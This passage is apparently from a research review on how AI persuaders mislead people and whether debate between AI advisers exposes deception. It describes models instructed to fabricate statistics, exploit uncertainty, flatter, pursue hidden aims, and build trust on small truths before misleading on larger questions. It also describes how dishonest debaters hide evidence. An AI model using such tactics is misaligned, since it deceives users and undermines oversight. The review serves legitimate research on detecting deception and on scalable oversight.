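Information manipulation succeeded in Yeo and colleagues' study, although false claims were not reliably more persuasive than true ones in the political experiments. Differences in design may explain the apparent conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to fabricate had little effect on what their model wrote, while Yeo and colleagues had each message written to use its strategy. Yeo and colleagues also chose issues on which many people were neutral. Real evidence about subjects like the acceptable risk of a Mars mission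 is scarce, so fabrication probably helps a persuader more there than in an argument about housing or taxes.

The experiment can't measure S, the share of persuasion that depends on freedom to make false claims. Information manipulation includes both fabrication and selective use of real data, so some of its advantage may have come from paltering. Each strategy also had only about 20 messages, all from the same model, so a few unusually good ones could have affected its ranking.

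### Why a coherent story survived doubts about its details

Among participants who changed their minds, 52.8% said the AI's answer felt like logical reasoning, and 49.1% said it helped them see the problem from a new perspective. Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while reading messages that used the two strongest strategies.

Some of these people doubted the statistics but were still persuaded. One participant, who strongly opposed a ban on selling petrol cars, read an invented claim that electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by more than 90%. The participant wasn't sure the numbers were real but thought the general point could be right, and moved to a neutral position. Another thought a statistic was absurdly high but found the situation plausible without it.

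A reader can reasonably accept part of an argument after rejecting one of its numbers. Someone who doubts that emissions would fall by 90% may still think they would fall by a smaller amount. But the false figure can still do harm by drawing attention to a causal story the reader hadn't considered and making it seem better supported than it is. Without the figure, the message gives no evidence of how large the benefit would be.

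This also limits what fact-checking can achieve. Telling a reader only that the 90% figure is false may not reverse their change of opinion, because they didn't end up relying on the figure.

Uncertainty exploitation moved people's attention from what they could check now to what might happen later, and from their own concerns to society's. One participant considering drone regulation worried mainly about hidden cameras, but came to support regulation more broadly after reading about collisions with aircraft. Another said the AI became more persuasive when it discussed future consequences, because nobody knows the future.

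How much of this was deception is debatable. Drones can collide with aircraft, and a person who hadn't thought of that has learned a real reason to regulate them. The message was deceptive in treating a possible harm as a reason to act unless someone can prove it won't happen. It contained both the real reason and the deceptive argument, so a change in the person's rating doesn't show which one caused it. Ten interviews also can't show how common either response was, and people often don't know why they changed their minds.

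### What protected people

Knowledge and reflection seem to have protected people from different strategies. When a message opposed their view, people who were more familiar with the topic were swayed less by information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation. People who scored high on the cognitive reflection test were more resistant to topic manipulation and manipulative framing, which relies on slanted wording.

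We would expect roughly this if people can find faults in a text by thinking about it but need background knowledge to recognize false premises. For example, a reflective person can notice that a message attacks the other side's motives instead of answering its argument, but needs to know something about medicine imports to doubt an invented figure for counterfeit drugs.

It may also explain why reflection helped in this experiment but not in Danry and colleagues' test with headlines. People reading a 250-word policy argument can examine how it reaches its conclusion, while a headline and a one-sentence explanation give them much less to examine.

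Motivation had a weaker effect. How important people found a topic made no overall difference to how easily they were persuaded, but Yeo and colleagues report that people who cared less were more easily moved by emotional manipulation and manipulative framing. The logic-based strategies may also have done well because the messages were short. The researchers suggest that emotional appeals and false authority could become more effective over a longer relationship with a chatbot.

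### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested tactics in conversations rather than single messages. The 233 participants talked with an AI agent about hypothetical decisions, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after the conversation.

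Each person talked to one of three agents. The first was neutral and tried to help them. The second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. The third had the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. "Deceptive" here refers mainly to the hidden aim. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
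|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with only a hidden aim), but the pattern is the same. The hidden aim made a large difference to the rate of harmful choices, and the list of tactics did not raise it further. In people's ratings of the options, the tactics were associated with a somewhat larger effect for financial decisions and a smaller one for emotional decisions.

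The tactics may also have made people more suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative agent and nobody for the neutral one. Most people still found both manipulative agents helpful.

This doesn't mean that plain argument is as effective as manipulation, because the researchers told both manipulative agents to influence people covertly, and a capable model can probably flatter or distract someone without a list of tactics. The agent that had the list seems to have relied little on fabricated information, which it used in only 3.9% of its financial replies and 1.9% of its emotional ones. It more often tried to make people feel good, a tactic that fact-checking would not detect.

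People may also choose more carelessly when nothing is at stake, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gives some decisions real consequences. It extends the tests Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model, with experiments on public policy, finance and health involving participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether it changes what people believe and do, because a model could use such techniques often without success. They also examine whether particular techniques are associated with larger changes. Such a link wouldn't prove that the technique worked, since a model might use more pressure on people who were already resisting.

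A model can also use persuasive language without a hidden aim. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people facts about a student or a working adult and asked them to judge whether the student would pass a course or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations supported GPT-4o's own predictions, so they were not deceptive in the sense of deliberately arguing for a wrong answer, though the predictions were wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

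People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive, with exaggerated and manipulative language, did not significantly increase how often people followed it. If strong language were the main source of persuasion, these explanations should have worked best. This result also weakens the case that confident wording explains why Claude did so well in the quiz, although the two experiments used different tasks and measured wording differently.

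Relying more on the AI didn't make people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions by about as much as on right ones, and sometimes by more. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who also saw an explanation.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

The neutral style may also help a deceiver. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people correct answers with ordinary explanations and deceptive answers, which were incorrect but came with explanations intended to keep people's trust. Participants trusted the two almost equally, and most said they based their trust on the explanation rather than on the facts or the AI itself.

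People trusted wrong answers most when the explanation resembled a real expert's, with a neutral tone, authoritative evidence and the kind of reasoning normal for the subject. Styles that didn't suit the subject sharply reduced trust. Readers in this experiment often couldn't tell good reasoning from reasoning that only looked good. It is reasonable to trust both equally when they look the same, so the result doesn't show that people ignored the arguments.

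People were more easily misled on harder tasks. They were also more easily misled in subjects that depend heavily on facts, such as medicine and business, than in mathematics and law, which Fan and colleagues describe as more dependent on logic. A reader can follow the steps of a short calculation and find the mistake, but can't tell from the wording of a medical explanation whether the trial it cites took place. The subjects may have differed in other ways, such as how familiar they were to the participants, so this comparison alone can't show that people were harder to mislead because they could check the reasoning.

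## How people adjust to an adviser that misleads them

Someone who can't tell that an AI has invented a medical trial may still learn, after a few bad answers, that its advice isn't worth following. Most of the experiments described so far gave people little chance to learn this, because each person had only one conversation with an unfamiliar persuader. If people learn quickly, deception is less effective in everyday use than those experiments suggest, but if repeated conversations mainly make people more trusting, it is more effective. A "deceptive" adviser here is one that argues for a wrong answer because its instructions require it.

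### Why people usually believe what they hear

People are poor at spotting lies. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. Participants were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, so they tended to believe what they heard.

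Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposes that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Levine considers this sensible because most of what people say to each other is honest and the presumption makes communication efficient, though it lets an occasional liar succeed. In his theory, what a speaker says, and in what context, matters more for detecting lies than signs of nervousness. If that is right, people lose little by being unable to see an AI's face, but they need something to compare its statements with.

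A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people judge honesty from whatever information they have, using something like Bayesian reasoning. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and conclude that the theories often predict the same behaviour. Under either theory, people should rely less on an adviser once they have evidence that it has misled them.

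### Learning which advisers to trust

Calibrated trust means relying on an adviser more when it has been reliable and less when it has not. Psychologists study it with the judge-adviser system, in which a "judge" answers a question, hears an adviser's answer, and then decides whether to change their own. In a review of this research, Jones and colleagues report that judges generally rely more on advisers who have been accurate.

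People can sometimes tell how good an adviser is without seeing the correct answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had people guess the year of events such as the signing of the US constitution, then gave them an adviser's guess and a range around it. People learned which advisers were better. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that an adviser has little idea, and someone who vaguely remembers that the signing was in the 1780s will distrust a guess of 1450. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which is a good strategy for anyone who is usually right.

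The advisers in those experiments gave only a number or a choice. An LLM can also defend a wrong answer, explain away an objection and sound confident, so people may find its advice harder to judge.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

To test this, Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, logic and probability. One was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards when the car accelerates (it moves forwards). Many of the right answers are surprising, and the students in the first experiment got only 49% right.

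Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which acted as an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. These covered two questions that the student had answered correctly and two that they had answered incorrectly, all with high confidence. The fifth conversation was the test described earlier, in which the adviser argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about, whether or not that answer was correct.

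The researchers allowed the model to lie and told it to build rapport. They warned students that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. In Experiment 1, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same task without this feedback. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students in the last conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Success with feedback | Success without feedback |
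|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Some unsure people would have switched answers anyway. The researchers estimated the probability of this as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence on the last question averaged about 0.21 in Experiment 1, which gives a baseline switching rate of about 40%.

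Students did adjust when they received feedback. The gap in success between the always-right and always-wrong advisers was large and statistically significant, although the evidence that the half-right adviser differed from either was weaker. But the always-wrong adviser still succeeded well above the 40% baseline. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can choose the opposite of what it recommends. A student who had noticed the pattern and expected it to continue would have kept their own answer.

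Feedback also made a reliable adviser's later falsehoods more effective. When the always-right adviser argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, it succeeded with 96% of students, compared with 71% for the half-right adviser. These figures come from only 24 and 21 students, but they show how a persuader can earn trust by telling the truth on small matters and then use it to mislead people on a large one.

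Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. Four wrong answers in a row cost it nothing.

### Talking people out of what they know

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. Students were also easy to persuade on the last question. Experiment 3 addressed both problems. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students' average confidence in these answers was 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

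Some students saw only a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: Backwards", instead of having a conversation. If people learn only whether a source is usually right or wrong, its record should affect how they respond to hints as well as conversations.

| | Feedback, adviser always right before | Feedback, adviser always wrong before | No feedback, adviser always right before | No feedback, adviser always wrong before |
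|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Feedback again made the difference. The 21% with feedback was not significantly above the rate expected by chance, which was under 3% for such confident people. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser talked nearly half of the students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. It did better than the always-right adviser, though that difference could be due to chance.

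The adviser's record also affected how often people switched after a hint, and this effect did not differ significantly from its effect in conversations. People may therefore have treated the record as they would that of any signal, without forming a special bond with the LLM through conversation. The arguments had a separate effect. Across all conditions, conversations succeeded 42% of the time and hints 17%. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, an AI's bare verdict produced most of the effect, but here people usually wanted to hear a reason, and every reason they heard supported a wrong answer.

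### Trust that starts high

Many students in the study by Jones and colleagues followed the adviser from the start, and a poor record then reduced its influence. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the adviser more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, counting only conversations where the adviser disagreed with the student, the always-wrong adviser persuaded students in 56% of first conversations and 35% of fourth conversations. For the half-right adviser, the rate fell from 77% to 54%.

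A good record may still help a little. In Experiment 4, which used OpenAI's newer GPT-5, an always-right adviser's success rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair, because GPT-5 was usually arguing for the truth in the first conversation but only half the time in the last. In an unplanned but better-matched comparison, success rose from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant.

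Truth-default theory would predict high trust at the start, and feedback is the sort of evidence that should end it. But a general presumption of honesty can't explain all of this trust, because human advisers in the same experiment won only 50% of their first disagreements. Participants hadn't been told whether their adviser was a person or an AI. GPT-5's arguments, or people's expectations of AI, must also have increased their trust.

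### Noticing errors without suspecting a motive

Students noticed the adviser's errors more than their answers suggest. In Experiment 1, they rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 3.0 for the always-right adviser, 4.6 for the half-right one and 5.6 for the always-wrong one. Even without feedback, students in Experiment 2 gave the always-right adviser 3.0 on average and the other two 4.0.

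Students who received feedback rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them. Someone can think an adviser is generally unreliable and still find its latest argument convincing, especially if they have no better idea of the answer.

Students were also unsure why the adviser was wrong. With feedback, they gave the always-wrong adviser 5.7 out of 7 for having made errors and 5.9 for having followed instructions to mislead them. The second explanation was the right one, since GPT-4.5 could have answered correctly if the researchers had asked it to. Students did have some sense of the adviser's intent, because without feedback in Experiment 3, they rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one.

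How people respond to an adviser's error should depend on whether they believe it was honest or deliberate. An adviser that makes an honest mistake about physics may still be reliable about history, so it makes sense to keep consulting it on other subjects. One that misleads people on purpose could do so on any subject, and its reassuring explanation of an earlier error could be part of the deception.

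### Human advisers and the value of a record

The researchers recruited 386 American adults online for Experiment 4, and some of them served as advisers. Human advisers and GPT-5 received similar instructions and argued for whichever answer they were assigned. Everyone seeking advice got feedback, and in the first four conversations the adviser was either always right or right half the time.

Across all five conversations, people ended with the answer GPT-5 argued for 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. GPT-5's record mattered a lot in the last conversation, where it persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right earlier and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

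Humans may have gained little from being right because they explained the right answers badly. When they argued for the truth, 35% of their conversations included a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, compared with 4.8% of GPT-5's. A participant who hears false claims and then learns that the conclusion was correct has little reason to expect good advice next time. Another possibility is that people expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so give more weight to a machine's record.

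The humans were also less persuasive when they had to lie. In the last conversation, they persuaded 43% of people when they argued for a wrong answer that they had chosen themselves in the initial quiz, but only 26% when they had chosen the right one. This differs from Google DeepMind's Web of Lies test, where human persuaders did about as well with wrong answers as with right ones, although that test measured their performance imprecisely. GPT-5 may have less trouble than people do in defending a claim it has the information to reject. In the last conversation, it succeeded 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood and 78% when it argued for the truth, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

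### Where the truth still helped

True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, which covered questions that students felt sure about, GPT-4.5 persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood.

The researchers estimated the effect of initial confidence using the first and last conversations from all four experiments where the adviser's position was independent of its record. The truth advantage for LLMs was about 1 percentage point among people who began 50% confident and about 17 points among those who began 90% confident.

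As people's confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the adviser's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% among those who were right, but only from 83% to 77% among those who were wrong. Knowledge probably mattered more than stubbornness, because stubbornness alone should have made both groups resist equally.

Confidence alone does little to protect people from being misled. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. The first conversations in Experiment 3 also showed little sign that the truth was more persuasive than falsehood. Among students who received no feedback, the adviser persuaded 65% when arguing for the truth and 59% when arguing for a falsehood.

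The conversations helped people spot falsehoods. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, true one-line hints were no more persuasive than false ones, so people weren't just rejecting answers that sounded implausible. They needed to hear the case for an answer before they could find a problem with it.

Sometimes the model identified the error before the person did. One question was when a jar of sourdough starter would be half full if the starter doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, LLMs abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where they argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for the truth.

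Leaving out the conversations where the model gave up brought the overall truth advantage just below statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained. It isn't clear that they should be left out, since a position that is hard to defend consistently is at a disadvantage in an argument. The model may have given up because a knowledgeable person had left it without a good answer.

### Flattery and the effort of thinking

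The researchers also used GPT-5.5 to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. Only 51 contained a misleading statement without an outright false one. GPT-4o had used plenty of true material to promote conspiracy theories, but a physics question with one right answer offers fewer true facts that support a wrong one. The count is uncertain because even the human coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

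In an analysis of the tactics together, only flattery and misleading statements predicted success among LLM advisers. Flattery, which meant complimenting a person's intelligence or reasoning, multiplied the odds of success by 1.83. That would raise a 50% success rate to about 65%.

Flattery predicted successful persuasion, but this doesn't prove that it persuades people, since an adviser may compliment someone because they are already coming round to its view. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and took account of what the person had said before it. Flattery still predicted success, but they didn't randomly assign advisers to flatter people. Flattery also isn't essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

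People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the adviser succeeded about 4 percentage points less often with people who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly at first but were no harder to persuade.

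This partly matches the results of Yeo and colleagues, who found that reflective people resisted some deceptive techniques and people familiar with a topic resisted others. Self-rated expertise may be too crude a measure of the relevant knowledge, since a student who has taken several physics courses may never have thought about how a balloon moves in an accelerating car.

### Quiz takers who learned without feedback

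The quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which the same persuader gave both honest and dishonest advice, seem to contradict the finding that people need feedback. The researchers revealed the correct answers in a debriefing at the end, and they don't mention any feedback between questions.

Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Compliance with its right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be due to chance. The pattern for DeepSeek was similar, with falls of 1.29 points for wrong answers and 0.43 for right ones. Compliance with human persuaders did not decline significantly for either kind of answer.

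One explanation is that people tired of how LLMs write. Another LLM counted more repetitive features in Claude's and DeepSeek's messages than in human persuaders' messages. But if repetition alone had put people off, Claude should have lost about as much persuasiveness when arguing for right answers as when arguing for wrong ones.

A general loss of trust doesn't fit the results well either. Someone who stopped listening to Claude would have to guess on questions they didn't know, so they would agree less often with both its right and its wrong answers. The quiz takers seem instead to have become better at spotting the wrong answers. This conclusion is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers don't report a direct test of the difference between the two declines.

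After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their overall compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Among people who talked to human persuaders, compliance hardly differed (59.1% against 60.0%). This suggests that the gap with Claude doesn't arise simply because people who resist once know more and are likely to resist again, since that should also be true of people who talked to human persuaders.

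### Prior knowledge as a kind of feedback

People's prior knowledge could explain why the two studies differ. A quiz taker who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has reason to trust Claude less when it insists on another city, even without feedback on the answer. Quiz takers working alone got about 70% of the questions right, so their own knowledge was a fairly good check on the persuader. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, did no better than guessing.

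Jones and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that made it almost impossible for students to check the adviser against their own beliefs, for example by seeing whether it agreed with answers they felt sure of.

| First four questions | Always-right adviser | Always-wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Two the student got right | Agrees on both | Disagrees on both |
| Two the student got wrong | Disagrees on both | Agrees on both |
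| Score by the student's own beliefs | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

To this student, the two advisers look equally good. Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced agreement this way, and note that this may have prevented the kind of learning Pescetelli and Yeung found. The balance would also explain why students could resist some false claims in the early conversations and still trust the adviser later. The students disagreed with the adviser on two questions, but on two others it had confidently told them they were right.

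If this explanation is correct, people can sometimes discover for themselves that an adviser is wrong by asking it about things they know. But people usually consult an AI about things they don't know, where they are least able to notice its errors. A persuader could also stay accurate on subjects they know and mislead them only on unfamiliar ones.

No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues used a quiz with twice as many questions and offered bonuses for accurate answers, which may have made people more careful. Researchers could test the explanation by giving everyone the same unreliable adviser and varying only how many of the early questions have answers people are sure to know.

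### Longer use and rarer errors

The finding that people can't adjust without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university talking to GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Experiment 4 used older participants and a newer model, but it always gave feedback, so it can't show whether the finding holds for that group or that model. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and the researchers measured their beliefs right after each conversation. In Experiment 1, those conversations averaged 1.2 minutes.

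People who use an AI for months might adjust better, because they can compare its answers with other sources and see how its advice turns out. They might also adjust worse, because they grow attached to it or stop checking its answers. Everyday feedback is also often late or ambiguous. Someone who follows bad career advice and doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the advice was the reason.

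Real advisers are also unlikely to be wrong every time. Suppose an AI misleads someone in one answer out of 20, at random. If they check 13 answers, the probability that they find no error is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. If they check only one answer in ten, they would need to receive about 130 answers to have a roughly even chance of finding a misleading one.

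## Whether an opposing debater exposes deception

Someone who can check only a few of an AI's answers could ask a second AI to argue against the first. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. As in the experiments on single advisers, "deceptive" means arguing for an assigned wrong answer.

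If people can't tell a true answer from a convincing one, training a model on their ratings teaches it to be convincing. AI developers are interested in debate because an opponent that points out errors might let people judge answers on subjects they know little about.

### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, agents trained on the game should learn to tell the truth, because lying would make them lose.

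In one example, two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of objections until an agent has no reply, and doesn't need to think of these points or compare every possible holiday.

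An opposing debater exposes deception only if it can find the flaw in a false argument, the judge can recognise the flaw once someone points it out, and the dishonest debater can't hide it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The honest debater asks for a separate count for each half of the range. The dishonest debater might say 15 up to 50 and 11 above it, which adds up to 26, but at least one of those figures must be wrong. The honest debater can count primes too, so it challenges the 11 and asks its opponent to split that range again. After about seven rounds, or about 20 for a range of a million numbers, they are arguing about a single number. If the dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime, the judge only has to check that 7 × 13 = 91.

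Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a short debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single unopposed answer can settle only problems in NP, which is probably a smaller class.

Real debaters make mistakes, and they need evidence they can't fake. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither side can reveal the coin. In their small experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing genuine pixels to a simple program acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

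### One disputed passage

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a debate about a science fiction story in which an alien ship is carrying off a group of humans. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering the humans unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them.

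The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased "if you arrive in a damaged condition", and argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is real, so this is a kind of paltering, and someone who hasn't read the story might accept it. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship telling the passengers, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

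That line exposes the flaw, and a judge can see why without reading the story. No quotation can prove that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but lying about it would be risky because the opponent could refute the claim with one line. If the opponent doesn't refute it, the judge has some reason to believe it. Without an opponent, the judge would have seen only the first quotation and might not have known what else to ask for.

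The dishonest side responded by calling the honest argument deceptive for leaving out that the ship had caught the passengers "like rabbits in a snare". The honest argument did leave this out, but the detail has nothing to do with bounty hunters. A judge can therefore hear both sides accuse each other of deception, and has to work out which accusation matters.

### When reading both sides didn't help

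In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers who knew a text argued for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. People who hadn't read the whole text didn't answer more accurately when they read both arguments.

The two-turn experiment added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers paid writers a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could look through the story during that time. They always saw the quotations that writers on both sides had chosen, but only sometimes saw the arguments. The table gives the judges' final answers.

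| What judges saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference. When judges had a stronger reason to abstain if they were unsure, they were wrong 13.3% of the time with the arguments and 13.7% without them. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, because two people who graded a sample of the arguments gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10, and rated those for the correct answers higher.

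The experiment compared people who saw a full debate with people who saw only the quotations from one, rather than with people who had no help. The team had already found that the quotations made people more accurate. The arguments seem to have added little once people had seen the best evidence from each side.

### When only the debaters can read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but didn't let judges read the stories. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages in each turn, and the software highlighted these so judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Because the stories were fictional, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew, and nearly all began with close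 to 50% confidence in each answer.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that even people who had read the stories would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or mistaken.

Consultants arguing for a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, but debaters arguing for one won only 16% of the time. Honest debaters lost little by facing an opponent. If about half of the consultants were honest, judges' overall accuracy of 74% with consultants implies that they believed the honest ones about 88% of the time, compared with 84% for honest debaters. Debate therefore helped almost entirely by making deception less successful.

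The researchers also read the sessions with human advisers that judges got wrong and identified the causes. A session could have more than one.

| What went wrong | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
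| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

In consultancy, dishonest advisers often succeeded by hiding evidence. In debate, the honest side more often failed to find or use it, or the judge failed to recognise its importance. There were only about 25 mistakes in each group, so the percentages are rough.

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why debate helped their judges but not those in the earlier experiments. Their judges depended entirely on the debaters for information about the story and could question them. The debates also had no fixed end, so a liar always had to expect another reply. Part of the difference may also be that Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues compared two advisers with one.

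The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges as a consultant. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

### AI debaters selected for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers limited each debate or consultancy to 900 words, so debaters couldn't win by supplying more text than a consultant. As before, only the advisers could read the story, and software marked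 which quotations were genuine.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript, so interaction may not explain as much of the earlier success as Michael and colleagues thought.

Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after an initial training period. In the experiments on single advisers, students without feedback kept trusting an adviser that had always been wrong. An opponent seems to partly substitute for feedback by telling people what is wrong with an answer before they accept it.

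In a separate test, an LLM judge was least accurate when debaters could make arguments without the quotation system. It was most accurate when they could only quote, because adding arguments helped the dishonest side. As in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, the evidence was more useful than the arguments about it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different plot.

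### Why persuasive skill can help or harm

Khan and colleagues also compared advisers of different skill, using LLMs as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

Consultancy is the simpler case. If honest consultants convince the judge a share T of the time and dishonest ones a share F, and half of the consultants are honest, then

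accuracy in consultancy = (T + 1 − F) ÷ 2

If T is 80% and F is 40%, accuracy is 70%. If the consultants become more skilled, raising T to 90% and F to 70%, accuracy falls to 60%. If every consultant always succeeded, accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Greater skill lowers accuracy whenever it helps dishonest consultants more than honest ones. This is likely when honest consultants already succeed most of the time and have little room to improve. Khan and colleagues add that ordinary training already makes models good at defending correct answers, so extra optimisation may mainly improve their defence of wrong ones.

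In debate, both sides become more skilled, so what matters is the gap between them. Khan and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If C is the rating of the debater with the correct answer and I is the rating of its opponent, then

chance that the judge chooses correctly = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((I − C) ÷ 400))

The judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the two sides' ratings, so it stays the same if both rise by 300 points. If the correct side's lead grows from 100 points to 200, accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. Khan and colleagues found that this lead grew as models became more persuasive.

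Quotations probably explain part of this. Debaters can quote only what is in the story, so greater skill helps an honest debater find the decisive line but doesn't let a dishonest one make one up. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it chose poor quotations, a problem that greater skill would fix. If debaters could invent their evidence, skill might help the dishonest side just as much.

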